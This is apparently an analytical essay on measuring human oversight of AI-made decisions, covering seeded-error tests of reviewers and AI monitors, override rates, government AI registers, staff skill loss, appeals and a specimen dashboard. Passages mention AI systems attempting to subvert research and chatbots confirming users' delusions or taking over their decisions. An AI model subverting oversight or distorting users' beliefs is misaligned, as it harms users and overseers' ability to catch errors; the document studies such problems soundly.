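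The test needs correct cases as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who rejected every claim would catch all 50 errors without distinguishing good claims from bad. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on scientific papers, and its design would work for people too. For each of 30 papers, the researchers prepared one clean copy to measure false alarms and three copies with planted errors, which they graded as subtle, clear or blatant. They spread the errors across copies so that no single copy had an unrealistic number.

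The frequency of seeded errors matters for the same reason. If reviewers found something wrong in half of their claims, they would start to expect errors. Real errors can be much rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* cites figures for AI summaries of clinical notes, in which 1.47% of cases contained invented content and 3.45% left something out. If 5% of the office's 600 reviewed claims are really wrong each month, adding ten seeded errors a month for five months would raise the rate only to about 6.6%.

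Choosing which errors to plant is harder. Testers tend to plant mistakes they can anticipate, an objection raised in the forum discussion of *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. The office could base some of its planted errors on past mistakes that a reviewer approved and an appeal later uncovered, though this would still leave out mistakes nobody discovered.

Airports and laboratories already run such tests. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images and records how often the screeners spot them. American clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the human reviewers at AI companies, although their own organisation, Apollo Research,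 has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors this way. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

Testers also have obligations to claimants and staff. If the claimants are fictional, no real family is wrongly refused or waits longer because of an altered file. Each seeded claim needs a hidden marker that stops any payment or letter if a reviewer misses the planted error. The risk is greater with software, because a planted security flaw that reviewers approve could reach customers unless something else blocks it. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when, and managers should see results only for the team as a whole. If individual scores affected pay, caseworkers would have a reason to reject anything slightly unusual, and claimants would face delays.

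Seeding errors at random across all AI decisions, including those nobody is due to review, would measure the effective oversight rate directly, without multiplying separate rates. If the office seeded 200 errors among the claims its system settles, about 20 would reach a reviewer. Reviewers might notice 8, and 7 might lead to a corrected result, so the effective oversight rate would be about 3.5%. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies, counting the seeded flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They also suggest giving senior staff flawed proposals from AI agents on major decisions and counting how many the staff override.

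### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Many organisations already record how often staff override an AI system, which is much cheaper than seeding errors. But the override rate mixes the system's errors with the reviewers' vigilance and their own mistakes:

override rate = error rate × share of errors overridden + (100% − error rate) × share of correct decisions overridden

The table shows three imaginary offices whose staff review every AI decision and override about 2% of them.

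| Office | AI decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions that staff override | Correct decisions that staff override | Override rate | Wrong results left per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5% | 80% | 0% | 2.0% | 5 |
| B | 10% | 20% | 0% | 2.0% | 80 |
| C | 2% | 10% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 36 |

Office A has a good system and attentive staff. Office B sends out sixteen times as many wrong results as Office A. In Office C, staff make the results worse, because they wrongly overturn about nine correct decisions for every error they fix. Someone who knew the system's error rate could detect the problem in Office B, but would have to recheck a sample of the overrides to detect the one in Office C.

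The same reasoning applies to the 93% approval rate for agents' requests. That rate would indicate excellent oversight if 93% of the requests were harmless and users refused the rest, but almost none if users refused 7% more or less at random. A sudden drop in the override rate is still worth investigating, especially if neither the system nor the mix of cases changed that week.

### Public registers of government AI

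Voters and claimants can't run tests inside a ministry, so they depend on what governments publish. The United States publishes an annual inventory of federal uses of AI. The 2025 edition appeared on 14 April 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and lists 3,611 uses. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them.

Even basic counts of federal AI use vary. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 56 agencies and 105% growth in use cases in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 41 agencies and 69% growth. The growth rates differ mainly because GovExec starts from 1,757 use cases in 2024, whereas Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130.

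*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), contains the form that agencies fill in. Agencies describe each system's purpose, outputs, supplier and stage of development. For deployed systems that they classify as high-impact, they must also report on testing, independent review, monitoring and operator training, and state whether there is a fail-safe and an appeal process. The fail-safe doesn't have to involve a human, since a program that shuts down automatically could qualify. Agencies don't have to report how many decisions the system makes, how many a person reviews or how many that person changes, so nobody can calculate coverage, detection or correction from the inventory.

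Researchers can calculate the share of systems with a stated safeguard, but many answers are missing. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, built from OMB's data file, counts 445 high-impact systems. Agencies reported an established fail-safe for 37 of them and an established appeal process for 16, but answered neither question for 317. The share with a reported fail-safe is 8% of all high-impact systems, or 29% of the 128 with an answer.

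The 445 may include systems that agencies have not deployed, and leaving the answer blank is legitimate for those. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact systems and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. GAO, Congress's audit office, had earlier recommended that fifteen agencies add required information to their inventories.

The definition of "high-impact" creates a further gap because it covers only systems whose output is the principal basis for a decision. Brookings found 32 systems that agencies had flagged under the previous definition but downgraded in 2025, including nine Justice Department systems for law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. That may well be true, but the benefits office could have said the same in its first year and avoided the questions about safeguards,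 even if caseworkers signed the system's letters unread.

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to describe algorithmic tools that affect the public, comes closer to measuring oversight. Its fields include how the tool fits into a decision, how often staff use it, what decisions people make, how they review the output, what training they need, and how the public can appeal. A good entry could therefore provide the number of decisions and the number that people review, which is enough to calculate coverage.

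However, these answers are free text, and a department can write that "a caseworker makes the final decision" without giving numbers. A researcher could still sort the entries by whether people review all, some or none of a tool's outputs. The result would be a share of published tools, not of decisions, so a tool that handles forty cases a year would count as much as one that handles a million. The register also held only a few dozen entries in early 2025, about a year after the government made them mandatory for central departments.

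Both governments could add four entries to their forms: how many decisions the AI system made in the past year, how many a person reviewed before they took effect, how many of those the reviewer changed, and how many seeded errors reviewers caught out of the total planted. For its second year, the benefits office might report 72,000 decisions, 7,200 reviewed, 144 changed and 20 of 50 seeded errors caught. Readers could then calculate that coverage was 10%, the override rate among reviewed claims was 2% and detection was about 40%. Without the seeded-error results, they couldn't tell whether the 144 changes had corrected most of the errors in the reviewed claims or only a few.

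## Whether people can still change course

Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses a family's benefits claim. If the caseworker notices, she can only send the claim back to the system, because nobody in the office can still work out what the family should receive. If she misses the mistake, the family has to appeal, and the appeal may take months or go to the same system. Her review counts towards the office's oversight share either way, even though it gives people little influence over the result.

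A dashboard therefore needs three more measures. Fallback capacity is how much of an organisation's work can continue without its AI system for a stated time. Retained skill is how well people do the work without AI compared with before they had it. Appeal figures cover how many people contest a decision, how many succeed and how long they wait.

### Running without the system

fallback capacity = work completed to the usual standard without the system ÷ work that normally falls due in the same period

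In its fifth year, the office receives about 480 claims each working day. When forty caseworkers did all the work, each settled about 12 a day. If the remaining eight could still work at that pace without the system, they would settle 96 claims a day, a fallback capacity of 20%. If a fifth of those claims had to be redone because the caseworkers were out of practice, fallback capacity would be 16%.

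The stated length of the failure matters. After one day, 384 claims are waiting, which the system can clear when it returns. After four weeks, nearly 7,700 families would be waiting, some of them behind on rent. The office could publish separate figures for a day, a week and a month.

The office could test how well caseworkers manage without the AI system by giving them a random sample of new claims, blocking their access to the system and timing them. This avoids switching the system off for a month, which would harm claimants. The office should still occasionally switch it off for a full day, which might reveal that staff can only reach the tax records through it. British financial regulators already require banks to set a limit on how long each important service could be disrupted, and to test whether they can stay within it. The regulators could ask banks to run the same test with their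 AI switched off.

The dashboard should count a backup AI system from another supplier separately. A backup would strengthen the council's position in a contract dispute, but it wouldn't mean that anyone in the office could decide a claim.

People have always let old skills go, and *Who's in Charge?* does not count every such loss as disempowerment. It gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. In its framework, a skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act according to their values. By that standard, the council needs enough skilled people to pay the most urgent claims and to tell whether the system is deciding the others correctly, but it needn't pay 32 idle caseworkers in case the system fails.

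### Do people keep their skills?

retained skill = success rate without AI now ÷ success rate without AI before adoption

A result of 100% means no loss, provided the cases are equally difficult. The easiest way to look for a loss is to ask people. In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage records. 68% said they learned more with AI, and 57% felt that AI had made their skills more valuable. Users with a high automation share, who hand over more whole tasks, were about as likely to report learning as everyone else.

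Anthropic acknowledges that these are self-assessments and don't rule out skill erosion. The sample also left out people with fewer than five sessions in the period, so it would miss anyone who had stopped using Claude because it was making them worse at their job.

People may also mistake what they can do with AI for what they can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles, first alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. They did better with AI than they did alone afterwards. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so this comparison doesn't show that the help caused the difference.

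Randomised experiments avoid that problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports one in which 168 people answered reading questions. The group given an AI assistant solved 76% of the last three problems after losing it, compared with 89% for people who had never had one. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes similar results among high-school students learning mathematics and programmers learning an unfamiliar software library, but cautions that none of this establishes lasting skill loss. The mathematics experiment also found that a tutor designed to guide students largely avoided the harm, so the effect depends partly on how people use AI.

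These experiments mostly tested people who were learning or had used AI only briefly. An office that loses its experienced staff should worry about learners too. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters seemed afraid of parts of their job or felt unable to do them without AI. The best evidence on whether experienced professionals lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy.

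In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). The study compared colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often doctors working without AI found at least one growth. The Polish study counted adenomas, a type of growth that can turn cancerous, and the Norwegian trial counted polyps of at least 5 mm.

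| Doctors | Before AI | After exposure to AI | Retained skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 79% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 96% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 114% |

The fall in Poland is large enough to matter to patients, though its 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of it. The apparent gain among Norway's inexperienced doctors came mostly from a change in which doctors did the work. The three doctors who had found the fewest growths before AI was introduced performed 299 of the group's 678 colonoscopies in the first phase but only 56 of 476 in the last. The gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy.

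Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss in either group. But their result for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so it is weak evidence against a moderate loss.

The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade after AI use stops. Even if it does, caseworkers at the benefits office would still be used to the system when an outage began, as the Polish doctors were. The Norwegian average covers months of work without the AI, so it could hide poor performance in the first fortnight.

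A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their unaided detection. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because the experience doctors gain over three years could mask a loss of skill. The colonoscopy studies make a temporary drop in vigilance plausible but do not prove a permanent loss of skill.

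*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Testing caseworkers only on routine claims could therefore falsely reassure the benefits office. Twice a year, the office could have each of its eight caseworkers settle 25 old claims without AI, including some with contradictory payslips or a recent separation. With 200 results, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. If the office has no baseline from before it bought the system, it could give the same claims to caseworkers in a city that still decides by hand and compare the results.

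### Do appeals change anything?

The office can collect appeal figures from its own case files. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims a month, 50 families appeal and 20 win. The success rate is 40%, but that leaves out wrongly refused families who never appealed. If independent staff recheck a random sample of refusals and estimate that 80 of the 1,000 were wrong, a better measure is:

share of wrong refusals corrected = successful appeals ÷ wrong refusals = 20 ÷ 80 = 25%

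Suppose the housing charity's chatbot helps more families appeal, so that 100 appeal and 32 win. The success rate falls to 32%, but the office corrects 40% of its wrong refusals. Someone who saw only the success rate would think claimants were worse off.

Appeal rates can be very low. In Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that the US government funds for older people, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests for prior approval in 2023, according to the research organisation KFF. More than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. The figures don't show which refusals involved AI or how many of the unchallenged ones were wrong.

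The office should measure waiting time from the family's first complaint to the corrected payment, and include appeals that are still open. Otherwise it could look fast by settling the easy appeals and leaving the hard ones open. It should also record who heard each appeal and whether a successful one led to a change in the system, because correcting one family's payment doesn't prevent the same problem for the next family.

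### When people hand over personal decisions

People have to suspect that a decision is wrong before they can appeal it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her partner is manipulative, and believes the answer, may never suspect that it is wrong. *Who's in Charge?* is the largest attempt so far to measure how often such cases occur. Two of its four authors also worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper.

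The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these outcomes. They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the disempowerment potential of the rest from "none" to "severe". The table gives the approximate rates that Anthropic published.

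| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, as when Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements, as when a user lets Claude settle what is right | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions, as when a user has Claude make many of her decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort users' beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Users mostly asked for the responses they got, with questions such as "what should I do?", and seldom pushed back.

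The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018% they had taken actions they seemed to regret. These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message Claude wrote may not come back to say so.

The ratings are less precise than they appear in the table. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything "mild" would pass it for every conversation that wasn't severe.

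The researchers measured the trend using over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of the increase. But the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, users may have had less reason to complain, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. The rise is a reason to keep measuring, but it isn't yet good evidence that people in general are giving up more of their judgement.

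Users tend to rate potentially disempowering conversations above average at the time, but below average after acting on them. This may reflect people changing their minds after living with the consequences, but the evidence is partly circular because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify users who had acted. A more worrying exception is users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. They still rated the conversations more favourably than average, so neither ratings nor complaints would reveal the problem.

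The researchers published their prompts, so other developers could run the same analysis. For a dashboard, Anthropic could repeat it every December on a random sample of all conversations, using the same model to rate them.

### Wages and taxes

For a whole society, the ability to change course depends partly on implicit control, the influence people have because companies and governments need their work. No official series measures it directly. Labour's share of income comes closest among the regular economic statistics:

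labour's share = pay and benefits of workers ÷ value of what the economy produces

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share in the nonfarm business sector at 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that labour's share worldwide had fallen 1.6 percentage points in twenty years, to 52.4%. The two figures cover different parts of the economy, so their levels aren't comparable.

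A fall in labour's share of income doesn't mean that workers are getting poorer. If output per hour rises by 5% and hourly pay by 2%, with prices unchanged, a labour share of 54% drops to about 52.5% even though workers earn more per hour. Companies would still depend a little less on labour for each dollar they produce.

It is hard to tell how much AI has contributed to the decline in labor's share of income. Much of the US decline happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, before modern chatbots existed. Economists have attributed it to foreign competition, weaker unions, earlier automation and the growth of large firms with few employees, but they disagree about how much each contributed. Labor's share also moves with the business cycle, because profits usually recover from a recession before wages do.

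AI could raise labour's share of income for a while, because data centres need electricians and the very high salaries of a few hundred AI researchers count as labour income. A dashboard should therefore also show the share excluding the top 1% of earners. To look for AI's effect, researchers could compare industries that delegate many decisions to AI with similar industries that delegate few, starting several years before adoption. This would require data on delegation that statistical offices don't yet collect.

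The other half of this indicator is how much governments rely on taxes from work. On average, OECD countries raise about half of their tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and corporation tax only about a tenth. These governments still depend heavily on people having jobs.

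However, the usual tax categories could hide a change. Income tax covers investment gains as well as wages. If AI companies' shares soared and their owners sold some, income tax receipts would rise, and the government would appear to rely more on its citizens' work when it relied on it less. Tax authorities could separate wages from investment income, since tax returns generally list them on different lines.

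Even an accurate tax series would be hard to interpret. Norway's government receives a great deal of money from oil and gas and still answers to voters, but the country was a stable democracy before it found oil. A government that loses wage tax revenue because of AI might also stay accountable if its courts, elections and press were already strong. The tax series would be more informative alongside evidence of whether votes still change what the government does, such as how soon newly eligible families are paid after a council raises the income limit for a benefit.

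## Building the dashboard from existing reports

Somebody has already started a dashboard like this, called *Tracking AI Influence*. It introduces visitors to gradual disempowerment and offers "key indicators" of AI's influence across economic, cultural and social systems. The page has spaces for three indicators and a news feed, but in a copy stored in May 2026 all of them contain only the word "Loading", apparently because the page fetches its figures each time somebody opens it. That copy doesn't show what the indicators were, where the figures came from or how old they were. A successor should print values, sources and dates in the page itself and keep a dated copy of each edition, because a tracker is of little use if readers can't look up last year's figures.

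The website's stated aim is to track the influence of AI systems over important functions of society, such as labour, creativity, governance and companionship. This is closer to measuring AI use than human control. For example, the share of news articles that AI drafts would fit this aim, but that share would be the same whether editors chose every story or had stopped reading the drafts.

### A specimen dashboard

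The sample dashboard below has ten indicators in four panels. Each figure's confidence mark depends on three conditions: someone outside the organisation being measured produced the figure, the data cover the whole group the indicator is meant to describe, and an earlier reading used the same method. A figure gets a high mark if it meets all three conditions, a medium mark if it meets two, and a low mark if it meets one or none.

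| Indicator | Definition | Latest figure | Source and possible frequency | Coverage | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | | | |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in skilled-human time, that leading models complete half the time | About a working week (November 2026) | METR, with each major model | Public models, mostly software tasks | Medium |
| Control of chips | Effective number of owners of AI chips | Not yet calculated | Epoch AI, every quarter | Known chips worldwide | None yet |
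| **Delegation** | | | | | |
| Planning by AI | Share of planning decisions that AI makes in coding sessions | 30% (October 2025 to April 2026) | Anthropic, every month | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Low |
| Automated moderation | Share of restrictions on posts and accounts that platforms decide automatically | A separate range for each platform | DSA Transparency Database, every month | Restrictions that platforms must explain in the EU | Medium |
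| Automated benefits decisions | Share of payments and refusals that take effect without a person's approval | **No data** | Benefits offices, every month | None | None |
| **Oversight** | | | | | |
| Coverage | Share of agents' actions in which a person is involved | At most 73% (late 2025 to early 2026) | Anthropic, every quarter | Tool calls through one developer's API | Low |
| Detection | Share of seeded errors that reviewers catch at work | **No data** | Deployers, twice a year | None | None |
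| **Ability to change course** | | | | | |
| Fallback capacity | Share of normal work that staff can complete without AI for a day | **No data** | Deployers, every year | None | None |
| Retained skill | Success rate without AI, compared with before adoption | **No regular data** | Deployers, twice a year | A few medical studies | None |
| Appeals | Share of refusals that people challenge | About 12% (2023) | KFF, every year | Private Medicare plans in the US, with or without AI | Low |

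Nothing gets a high mark. Labour's share of income could appear underneath as background, since it covers a whole economy and changes for many reasons besides AI.

A dashboard of human influence needs both scores with uncertainty estimates and written explanations of events behind them. International IDEA already publishes both for democracy. Its *Global State of Democracy Indices Technical Procedures Guide* describes measures for 174 countries, built from 154 indicators, most of which come with estimates of their uncertainty. Its *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2025) explains that the organisation's regular reports on events in each country are meant to put the yearly scores in context. On the dashboard, a note could explain, for instance, that coverage dropped in March because an office lost half of its reviewers.

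The dashboard should also state in advance what a change in each row would mean. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* does this for explosive economic growth. It follows 12 series, assesses how far each one points towards such growth, and currently finds no decisive evidence of it. In the dashboard, a rise in planning by AI would be ambiguous, while a fall in detection would usually be a bad sign.

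### Why the empty rows should stay

Many indices fill in missing values or leave them out. *AI amplified democratic backsliding*, which attempts to measure AI-related risks to democracy in 27 countries, combines 29 AI-specific indicators with 88 general ones. It estimated missing values only where the gaps appeared to be random and set a 30% limit on missing data. These precautions are sensible for an index, but gaps in oversight data are probably not random, because an office that suspects its reviewers catch very little has a reason not to test them.

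Suppose 5 of 20 offices run seeded-error tests, and their reviewers catch 70% of the errors on average. If a statistician assumes the same rate for the other 15, the estimated average for all 20 is 70%. If reviewers at those 15 offices actually catch 30%, the true average is 40%. It is better to print "5 of 20 offices tested", a count that can rise as more offices run the tests. Dropping the indicator because 15 offices have no figure would also avoid this mistake, but the dashboard would then not show how well reviewers detect errors.

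The dashboard should show why each missing figure is missing. If nobody has measured it, a researcher is needed. If the office has measured it but won't publish the result, a journalist or regulator may be able to get it released. No action is needed if the measure does not apply. The blank answers in the US federal inventory mix at least two of these cases, so they are hard to interpret.

Retained skill is hard to measure because the experiments take years. *I started with a workplace question*, a forum post about a survey of people's reliance on AI, calls for long-term experiments that test whether people can still challenge an AI system's output or finish the task alone.

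### Making unlike sources comparable

Our World in Data, which republishes other organisations' statistics, standardises country names, converts units, calculates figures per person and publishes its code. These steps are enough when two sources count the same thing in different units. OpenAI's "doing" messages and Anthropic's automation share measure different things, so the publishers have to agree on what to count before collecting the data.

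They could begin with a list of perhaps twenty types of decision, such as paying a benefit, rejecting a job applicant, refusing a loan or suspending an account. Each entry would specify what counts as one decision and when it takes effect. These definitions would help settle disputes. For example, if software ranks a job applicant 400th and no recruiter opens her file, the employer might say that nobody rejected her. The list should count this case as an automated rejection once someone else gets the job.

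AI developers need their own entries because entries about benefit payments would apply to few of them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking researchers how AI contributed to decisions to start or enlarge a training run, divide computing power between teams, or release a model. The answers would show whether AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged.

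Publishers should also report separately on the three kinds of oversight that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes. A person in the loop approves every decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in for exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. An office where one manager reads a monthly summary could claim 100% coverage if oversight means a person over the loop, but 0% if it means a person in the loop.

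An independent team could check whether developers apply the definitions the same way by writing 1,000 fictional conversations and running every developer's classifier on them. If one classifier labels 450 as delegated and another labels 380, the classifiers could account for seven percentage points of any gap between the companies. Fictional conversations protect users' privacy, but they may be easier to classify than real conversations, so agreement on the test would not guarantee agreement on those.

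Even with shared definitions, publishers need a fixed panel of users to separate changes in behaviour from changes in the mix of users. Suppose the delegation share rises from 40% to 50% in a year among all of a developer's users, but only from 40% to 43% among 10,000 accounts the developer followed throughout. About three points of the increase come from people changing what they do, and the other seven come from changes in who joined, who left and who used the product most. The developer should replace part of the panel every year, since people who stay for five years become less typical over time. Statistical offices could also follow a panel of workers, because somebody who moves from Claude to ChatGPT disappears from Anthropic's panel just when her habits change.

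A fixed set of old housing claims could serve as the panel for capability, provided the answers stay secret and the benefit rules don't change.

When a method changes, the publisher can use the difference between the old and new results for the same data as a bridge:

bridged figure = new figure − (new method's result on shared data − old method's result on shared data)

Suppose a developer's classifier gives a delegation share of 40% in 2026. In 2027, the developer runs both this classifier and its replacement on the same conversations, and the old one gives 42% while the new one gives 47%. In 2028, only the new one runs, and it gives 50%. Subtracting the five-point difference between the classifiers gives 45%, so delegation rose by five points in two years, not ten. This assumes that the difference stays constant, which becomes less likely as people find new uses for AI. The developer should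 therefore keep the old classifier and repeat the comparison every year or two.

### Who publishes and who supplies

Deployers, the organisations that use AI to make decisions, hold most of the missing data. Only the benefits office can report how many claims its staff reviewed, how many seeded errors they caught and how long it took to pay a family after an appeal. Developers can supply usage figures from fixed panels. Software suppliers could report for customers too small to compile their own statistics, such as a landlord with six flats. A company that screens tenants for thousands of landlords can count how many applicants its system turned away.

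Statistical offices are well placed to collect these figures, because they know how to draw samples and keep individual answers confidential. The OECD could maintain the list of decision types, since its member governments already negotiate definitions there. Stanford HAI could publish the results every year and reach more readers than a statistical office would. Moon and Boudreaux suggest a role for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which could add the make-up of decisive coalitions to the dimensions of AI risk that it measures. No company that the dashboard covers should publish it.

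Chan and colleagues rank possible oversight measures for developers by effort. The easiest are surveys of AI's part in high-stakes decisions, records of how researchers spend their time, and lists of which actions AI may take without approval. Counting incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research takes more work. The most demanding measure is to follow samples of AI-written code and analyses, and record how closely people reviewed each one and when any defects were found. Unfortunately, this measure also comes closest to showing whether people detect problems. A permission list shows which actions people have agreed to leave to AI, but not whether they notice problems in the rest.

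People affected by decisions could provide a check that doesn't rely on any institution's records. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) already runs an international survey, updated every two months, on how AI spreads and how much people trust it. *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* presents the survey as a complement to economic statistics and tests of AI models. CIP could also ask respondents whether an organisation had refused them something in the past year, whether they asked for a person to reconsider, and what happened next. Many respondents won't know whether AI was involved, so the questions should be about the refusal rather than the technology.

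### Laws that could supply the data

The European Union's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including its use in many decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits. *Article 26* of the Act requires deployers of these systems to assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they operate, keep their logs for at least six months and tell people when AI is used in decisions about them. Public authorities must also register the systems they use.

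Most of these duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved the date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, and warns companies that the dates for the Act's transparency duties have not changed. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, lists record-keeping and human oversight among the duties that the original proposal would delay.

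The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes unexpected difficulties with compliance to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. It also relaxes a general duty on organisations, which no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support such understanding. High-risk systems must still have competent overseers, but the change removes one possible reason for an office to test what its staff know.

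When the duties do apply, they will help with coverage more than with detection. Article 26, as reproduced on activeMind.legal, requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the supplier holds them, the benefits office will need a contract that gives it access. An office that deletes its logs after six months can't calculate a yearly figure unless it saves the monthly totals first. The logs also have to include what people did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the related point that reviewing a system's overall results requires a record of its actions and not just its predictions.

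*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. It asks for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the event that triggers intervention, a way to escalate problems and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A dashboard could show several of these as yes-or-no indicators. But an organisation could have all five and still have reviewers who miss most errors, because none of the five measures how well reviewers catch them.

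State laws in the United States provide less material for the dashboard. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, but it does not require an independent audit of how well their staff oversee AI. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would require deployers to assess the impact of high-risk systems and let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The law could have supplied data for the dashboard's appeals row, but legislators postponed it in 2025, so its current terms and dates would need checking before anyone relies on it.

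Banking looked more promising, because American regulators have long expected banks to document their models and track problems with them. But the 2026 revision of their guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). If a bank replaces its old scoring formula with a language model, the new model could therefore fall outside the guidance just when loan officers find its decisions harder to explain.

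### Cost, privacy, secrets and self-reporting

Collecting the missing figures would take a large organisation fairly little staff time. Suppose the benefits office, in its fifth year, rechecks 200 refusals at 40 minutes each, writes 50 seeded claims at an hour each, has its eight caseworkers work for a day without the system, and twice a year gives each of them 25 old claims to settle. This would take about 510 hours, or roughly a third of one full-time job, in an office that has cut 32 jobs. The same tests would be far too much work for a charity with four staff. Statistical offices could exempt small organisations and survey a sample of them, but the results would then be too imprecise to show much about any one town.

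Privacy is a smaller problem for claimants than for staff, because the dashboard needs only counts. The publisher can withhold any count below a minimum, as Anthropic does for tasks with few conversations. This would hide the smallest groups, which may have the most reason to worry. Combining several years of data would bring some of these groups above the minimum.

Staff have more to fear, because one of Chan and colleagues' proposals is software that monitors researchers' screens and uses AI to sort their activities into categories, such as writing code or reviewing AI output. They recommend reporting only averages and medians, and acknowledge that employees may still object. A weekly sample of volunteers would be less intrusive, though careful reviewers might be more likely to volunteer.

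Trade secrets are a stronger objection for AI developers, whose internal decisions may reveal their plans. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially and publish totals for the whole industry. This works badly in a very small industry. If there are only two companies, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn its rival's, though with three, two would have to share their figures to work out the third's. Industry-wide figures also hide extremes. If three developers have people review 90%, 90% and 0% of their agents' riskiest actions, the published average would be 60%, and readers couldn't tell that one developer had no human review. The government could publish how many companies fall below 50% without naming them, and keep the individual figures for its inspectors.

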